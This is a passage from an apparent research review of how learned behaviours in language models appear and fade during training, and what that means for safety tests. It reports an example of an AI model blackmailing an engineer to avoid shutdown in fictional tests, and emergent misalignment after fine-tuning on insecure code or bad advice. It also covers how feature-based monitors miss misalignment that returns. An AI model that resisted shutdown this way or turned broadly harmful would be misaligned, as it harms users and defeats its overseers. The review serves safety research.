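The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues selected a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general further training, the earlier checkpoint was more robust (53% versus 21%) to attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

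*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found no displacement. It tracked the parts of an in-context learning subcircuit through six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, up to about 4 trillion training tokens. The task was to label an item using labelled examples in the prompt. From the first checkpoint onwards, both models could copy a label that appeared more than once. Switching off 16 attention heads removed the preference for the repeated label, which ties copying to those heads.

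Later abilities built on copying. The 1B model learned to withhold a label on prompts whose right label appeared only once. It gave a label on 60% of these prompts at 315 billion training tokens and on 13% at 839 billion, but it never learned to retrieve the right one. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so it provides no evidence either way.

### Unfamiliar words

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied a narrower kind of ICL. In the sentence "The gluck is wug", a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun from its position alone. To test whether a language model can do this, they took the embeddings of some words, which are the lists of numbers the model stores for each token, and replaced them with random numbers, so that only the context could reveal the words' roles. They call success on this test *structural* ICL.

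Their evidence from natural language comes mainly from the MultiBERTs, a set of models that learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the model's internal representations of ordinary sentences, then tested it on sentences with random embeddings. Accuracy on these sentences rose sharply early in the model's training and fell to chance by the end. They saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B.

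Other test sentences, such as "The happy is dog", put a word's usual role in conflict with its position. Over time, the classifier's answers depended less on the word's position and more on its identity. The advantage of using context also shrank, faster for common words than for rare ones.

These results suggest that stored information replaces context on the same inputs. However, the researchers trained a new classifier for each checkpoint, always on ordinary words. Once the model has stored each word's usual role, the classifier can rely on that information even if the model still represents position. A drop in the classifier's accuracy therefore does not prove that the model has lost the ability to use context.

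The synthetic experiments avoid this problem because they test the model's own predictions. Anand and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial language with 10,000 words. The model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective and then produce the right pattern of words. Structural ICL again appeared early and then vanished, no matter how unevenly the words were distributed. The models could often still use context with familiar words. L2 regularization, which had preserved ordinary ICL in the 2023 transience experiments, did not preserve structural ICL.

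The paper's remedy is *active forgetting*, a method from earlier work that resets all the embeddings at regular intervals during training, in this case every 1,000 steps. The model then could not depend on what it had stored about each word, and it kept structural ICL almost perfectly. But it also stopped using stored information about common words, even though that information is often useful.

Anand and colleagues introduced *temporary forgetting*, which resets the embeddings only during an early part of training and then lets them develop normally. With suitable settings, the model used stored information for common words and context for rare or new ones. Because the resets act directly on the embeddings, they show that the decline in structural ICL depends on what the embeddings learn, but not which parts of the network carry out structural ICL.

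A version for finished models gives about 10% of the tokens in each fine-tuning batch random embeddings, then restores the original ones after every update. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large this way on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on simple logical arguments containing an unknown word improved substantially, while ordinary fine-tuning left it low. This shows that this kind of fine-tuning can teach a language model the ability, but not that GPT-2 once had it and lost it.

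### Delayed generalization in a mixture-of-experts model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a kind of grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues compared the loss on training text with benchmark scores in mathematics, code, common sense and science at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before giving it the benchmarks.

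Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Different texts reached this point at different times, and benchmark scores improved later. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this pattern *local grokking*, because there is no single moment when the whole model begins to generalize.

Li and colleagues define memorization differently from the way it is defined in small grokking experiments. OLMoE saw most texts about once, so it could have a low loss on a text before training on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization. The jumps in their curves are sharp partly because they sorted benchmark questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group's accuracy has to rise at about that step. They then matched the groups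 with training texts by similarity of content, which does not show that the texts caused the improvement.

The choice of experts for a text continued to change after the loss on that text had levelled off. The model came to route related texts through more similar sequences of experts, and its choices became more consistent from layer to layer. These measures correlated with benchmark accuracy, with coefficients of about 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. But with no more than ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate strongly. The study shows late improvement but does not identify an early method that fades.

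### How the studies compare

| Study | Early behaviour rises | Falls while loss improves | Another takes over on the same inputs | Both tied to parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Yik Siu Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* | Unclear | Internally | No | Later one only |
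| Yin and Steinhardt | Yes | In some heads | Unclear | Partly |
| Michaelov and Bergen | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but it recovers | Yes, for a time | No |
| *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | Present from the first checkpoint | No | No | Early one only |
| Anand and colleagues, natural language | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

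The main gap in the evidence is on the fourth test. The studies that most clearly track competing behaviours have not traced them to parts of the network, and the studies that examine individual attention heads have found early abilities that persist.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

In the handwritten-character task, researchers know exactly which labels a network can memorize and how often it has seen each one. Language models usually see each document about once, but the facts in them recur at very different rates. In OLMo-2's training data, "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times. A correct answer about either country could come from a stored fact, a rule or a combination of the two. With a table of sums, researchers can separate these possibilities by holding some examples out of training, but they can't easily do that with a language model.

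Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a behaviour may stop changing only because the updates have become small. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) controlled for this in an experiment that continued training from different checkpoints. It used the same fixed learning rate for every checkpoint of a given model, so that differences between them did not reflect their place in the original schedule.

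Late changes in the data cause a similar problem. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2-7B ranks the correct form of a word first. The model did so on 53% of prompts at the end of the main pretraining stage, and on 64% within 5 billion tokens of the second stage, which uses a different mixture of data. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the new mixture from that of further training. The final model is also an average of three second-stage runs, so it is not a checkpoint from any single run.

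Studying such changes through fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, but fine-tuning may not follow the same course. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on this kind of task, they did not see the order of changes they had expected from pretraining. The influence that was stronger at the start weakened and then fluctuated, but did not disappear. The competing influence overtook it, growing to more than ten times its own original strength.

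Early phases are easy to miss because they can end before the first public checkpoint. Yik Siu Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's training and found that frequency dominated most of their comparisons within the first 200 steps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how much leaving out early checkpoints can affect an analysis. It examined the weights that turn a model's internal state into token scores, using a tool that looks for features shared by many checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted the tool without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. A similar analysis of OLMo-2-7B found few early features that decayed, but that model has no public checkpoints before step 150.

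Overlapping solutions make interventions harder to interpret. Removing induction heads seemed to damage in-context learning considerably before Yin and Steinhardt distinguished induction heads from function-vector heads. Much of that damage came from heads that also had high function-vector scores.

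## What does stopping training early mean for safety?

The small-network results suggest a concern about safety testing, which has four steps:

1. A compute budget or a schedule decides when training stops, whether or not the network's behaviour has settled.
2. The solution that governs the output at that point may not be the asymptotically preferred one.
3. Safety tests on the finished model measure the solution in force at that point.
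4. Further training may replace that solution, and the test results would then no longer apply.

Experiments on small networks show clearly that training can end before a network switches from one solution to another. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run at 10,000 steps, their network would have had near-perfect training accuracy and shown no sign of the general rule. Singh and colleagues warn that a model's strategy may still change later in training even if it looks stable. The evidence from language models is weaker, because no pretraining study has yet traced the complete replacement of one solution by another to parts of the network.

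A developer who trains a model further may keep the same data and objective, which is the case described by models of a race between solutions. More often, the developer fine-tunes the model on different data, and a change in behaviour may then simply reflect what the model learned from the new data. The evidence that further training can undo a tested behaviour is much stronger for training on new data. Ungrokking is an intermediate case, because the network loses the rule it had learned after further training on a subset of the original examples.

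A model whose weights stay fixed after release cannot switch solutions in this way. The concern applies when a developer resumes training, a customer fine-tunes the model, or a developer trains a successor for longer and assumes the old test results still hold.

### Two directions

Stopping early can leave a model with a shortcut instead of a sounder rule, or it can preserve a general ability that longer training would replace with memorization. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with building weapons. The model could fit most of the examples by refusing whenever certain words appear, or by judging what the request is for. If it learns the word rule first, stopping early leaves a model that refuses a history student who uses those words but helps a weapon builder who avoids them. If it first learns to judge the purpose of requests but can eventually fit the examples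 better by memorizing them, longer training makes it worse at handling new requests.

This example is invented, but both orders occur in small networks, as grokking and the transience of in-context learning (ICL) show. Image generators also start to copy their training images if training continues too long, although copying starts later with larger datasets.

Tests at the end of training are more likely to reveal that a model uses a shortcut than that its general ability would fade with more training. A shortcut already gives wrong answers on suitable new examples, but an ability that would fade still passes the same tests, and the score doesn't indicate how long it would last.

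### Where current runs stop

A common measure of pretraining length is the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The ratio comes from a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to get the lowest loss, and models can keep learning past it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has compiled figures for models with downloadable weights, up to July 2025. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives two ratios:

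| Model | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (weights unreleased) | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
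| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025. By then, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this growth comes from mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is at 20 times the ratio if only active parameters are counted, but close to it if all parameters are counted.

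Small models are often trained far past the Chinchilla ratio. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports 15 trillion training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 6 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. That is about 1,900 and 860 tokens per parameter, or 94 and 43 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Most of these models went through their data about once, though Epoch AI assumed this for some of them. Figures for later training stages are scarcer. According to the table's notes, BLOOM, a 2022 model, was fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens after pretraining on 366 billion, and Llama 3.3's fine-tuning data included more than 25 million artificial examples. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, but the notes don't give the length of this stage.

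### Why these figures do not give a crossover time

We cannot tell from tokens per parameter whether a run has passed a crossover. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens has the same ratio as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion. At the same batch size, the larger model trains for ten times as many steps, and its size also changes how fast it learns each solution.

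Counting repetitions is closer to what the small experiments measured, but for a language model the result depends on what is being repeated. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, each character had been the query roughly 230 times when ICL and its replacement began to overlap, and 1,600 times when the overlap ended. A common country name may appear hundreds of millions of times during a language model's training, but most documents appear only about once. By this measure, the same training run goes far beyond the small network's overlap period for some facts but doesn't come close to it for most passages.

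A conversion formula would also have to include the number of items the model could memorize, which nobody knows for ordinary text, and the effects of the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. Wang and colleagues compared two image models of similar size trained on identical data, and memorization took almost 70 times as long to begin in one as in the other.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments offer more direct evidence about safety. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A model can fit such data narrowly, by writing insecure code, or broadly, by becoming harmful in general. This raises the question of which it learns first.

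Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested checkpoints from this kind of fine-tuning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. To measure misalignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and had another language model score the completions. They compared each model's scores with those of the same model trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat.

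Only two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task skill in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment scores fell sharply afterwards.

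The models still wrote insecure code at the end of training, so the broad behaviour was added to the narrow one. This is not a crossover, in which the slow broad solution would have replaced the fast narrow one, though the order of learning is similar. A weak tendency may also exist even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code control.

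Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint had both 90% of the task skill and unharmed alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical advice overlaps with the safety questions in the test, so the model learns both together. Even in the coding experiments, truthfulness sometimes declined before the model had learned much of the task, in one run while task progress was still 0%.

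Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. Such differences were small and shrank as they used more test questions. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell. This fits the medical results better than the coding ones, but the search covered only a few schedules and does not rule out a narrow solution.

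Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who measured efficiency and stability and found the general misaligned solution much easier to reach than a narrow one. This is evidence about which solution fine-tuning tends to find, but showing that one replaces the other would require measuring both over a single run.

### Training that improves only the test

Safety training can also produce a narrow solution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at the AI company Anthropic to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 cases that resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training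 answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens.

However, training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. A developer who relied on the original test would have overestimated the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues got the same test result by training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma. The resulting model also did better on the audits.

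The comparison is between training datasets, so it does not show a model moving from one solution to another over time. In a different experiment, researchers tested four versions of a small Claude model throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Three of the versions had first trained on documents about the principles Claude should follow. These three kept their advantage over the fourth, and alignment continued to improve.

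This result is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Anthropic's separate project on automated alignment research did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and none of these experiments measures a crossover.

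### Testing several checkpoints

Developers could test models throughout training, not only at the end. This adds only modest work for short runs. Testing eight checkpoints with three completions for each of Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 sentences takes 5,760 completions, or twice that with a secure-code control. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's online service may not have access to checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore tried a much lower learning rate on GPT-4o, which removed about 76% of the extra misalignment and kept 98% of the task skill.

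Checkpoint tests can miss changes between the saved points, as the swings in OLMo 3's scores show, and they don't show what would happen if training continued past the last one. Their results may also depend heavily on the test prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially change the measured misalignment of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Developers therefore need to keep the prompts fixed when comparing checkpoints, and to vary them to check how reliable the result is.

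### Training a copy past the planned stop

A developer could keep the planned model and continue training a copy to see what changes. Of the proposals, only this one tests directly for a later solution. It is expensive for pretraining, since training the copy for twice as long doubles the cost, and even a large extension may be too short. If the division run had stopped once the network fitted its training data, a tenfold extension would not have revealed a later solution.

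The extension may also differ from a longer run planned from the start. Learning rates are usually low by the end of training, so the developer must raise the rate again or accept very slow changes. Reusing the old data adds repetition, which favours memorization, while new data may change the preferred solution. A smaller model would take less compute to extend, but its crossover could come at a different time or not at all.

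Fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can extend them well beyond their usual length. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a few internal features that controlled emergent misalignment and penalized the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, with little loss of skill at the intended task. When they continued fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty, and tests at the usual stopping point would have missed this failure.

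### Repeating safety tests after further training

There is a strong case for testing a model again after every round of fine-tuning, because Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed within about 40 steps. Each round of testing costs little, but the total grows when many customers adapt the same model, and some of them may lack the means to test it properly.

The main difficulty is choosing the tests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests showed no strong change. In Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiments, only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a developer who tracked one could easily miss the other.

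In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Developers could therefore use this distance to pick out risky prompts before training begins. For three of the four datasets, however, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation.

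Tests after corrective training can also mislead. Rao and colleagues trained a misaligned model on only 40 examples of safe advice, and it seemed to recover and then to resist a second round of training on risky advice. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

### Tracking a growing solution from inside

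An internal measure could in principle give a warning before behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss did this for modular addition, but they could define it only after working out the network's final algorithm. For a language model, researchers would first have to find the relevant features, often separately for each model, and they could miss a solution that uses features they do not know about.

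Results on emergent misalignment show how serious this limitation is. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction the weights were moving. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn at about step 200, but it did not match the change in behaviour, and later rounds of training showed no similar signal. Li and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with misalignment depends on the training data. Removing the direction found with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long runs, the misalignment that returned seemed to use other features or layers, which a monitor limited to the original features would miss.

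### Is a slow harmful solution only hypothetical?

None of these experiments shows a safe language model becoming harmful just from training longer on the same harmless data. The misaligned models had learned from insecure code or bad advice, and in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, longer training made models safer. The concern about early stopping arguably extends results from toy tasks to a kind of solution that nobody has observed.

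A model may also become less safe by losing an ability that safety relies on, even if the solution it moves to is not harmful in itself. For example, if it came to rely more on stored habits than on its context, it might ignore a new restriction in its instructions. Small networks do lose ICL while their training loss improves, but it is unknown whether language models would lose the ability to follow new instructions in context in the same way. The lack of examples is weak evidence of safety, because developers rarely train a model far past its planned stopping point to look for one.

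The objection affects which precautions are worth taking. It is a good reason not to double the length of every pretraining run to look for a switch that may not exist, but it is a weak reason to skip retesting models after fine-tuning, because harmful changes during fine-tuning are already well documented.
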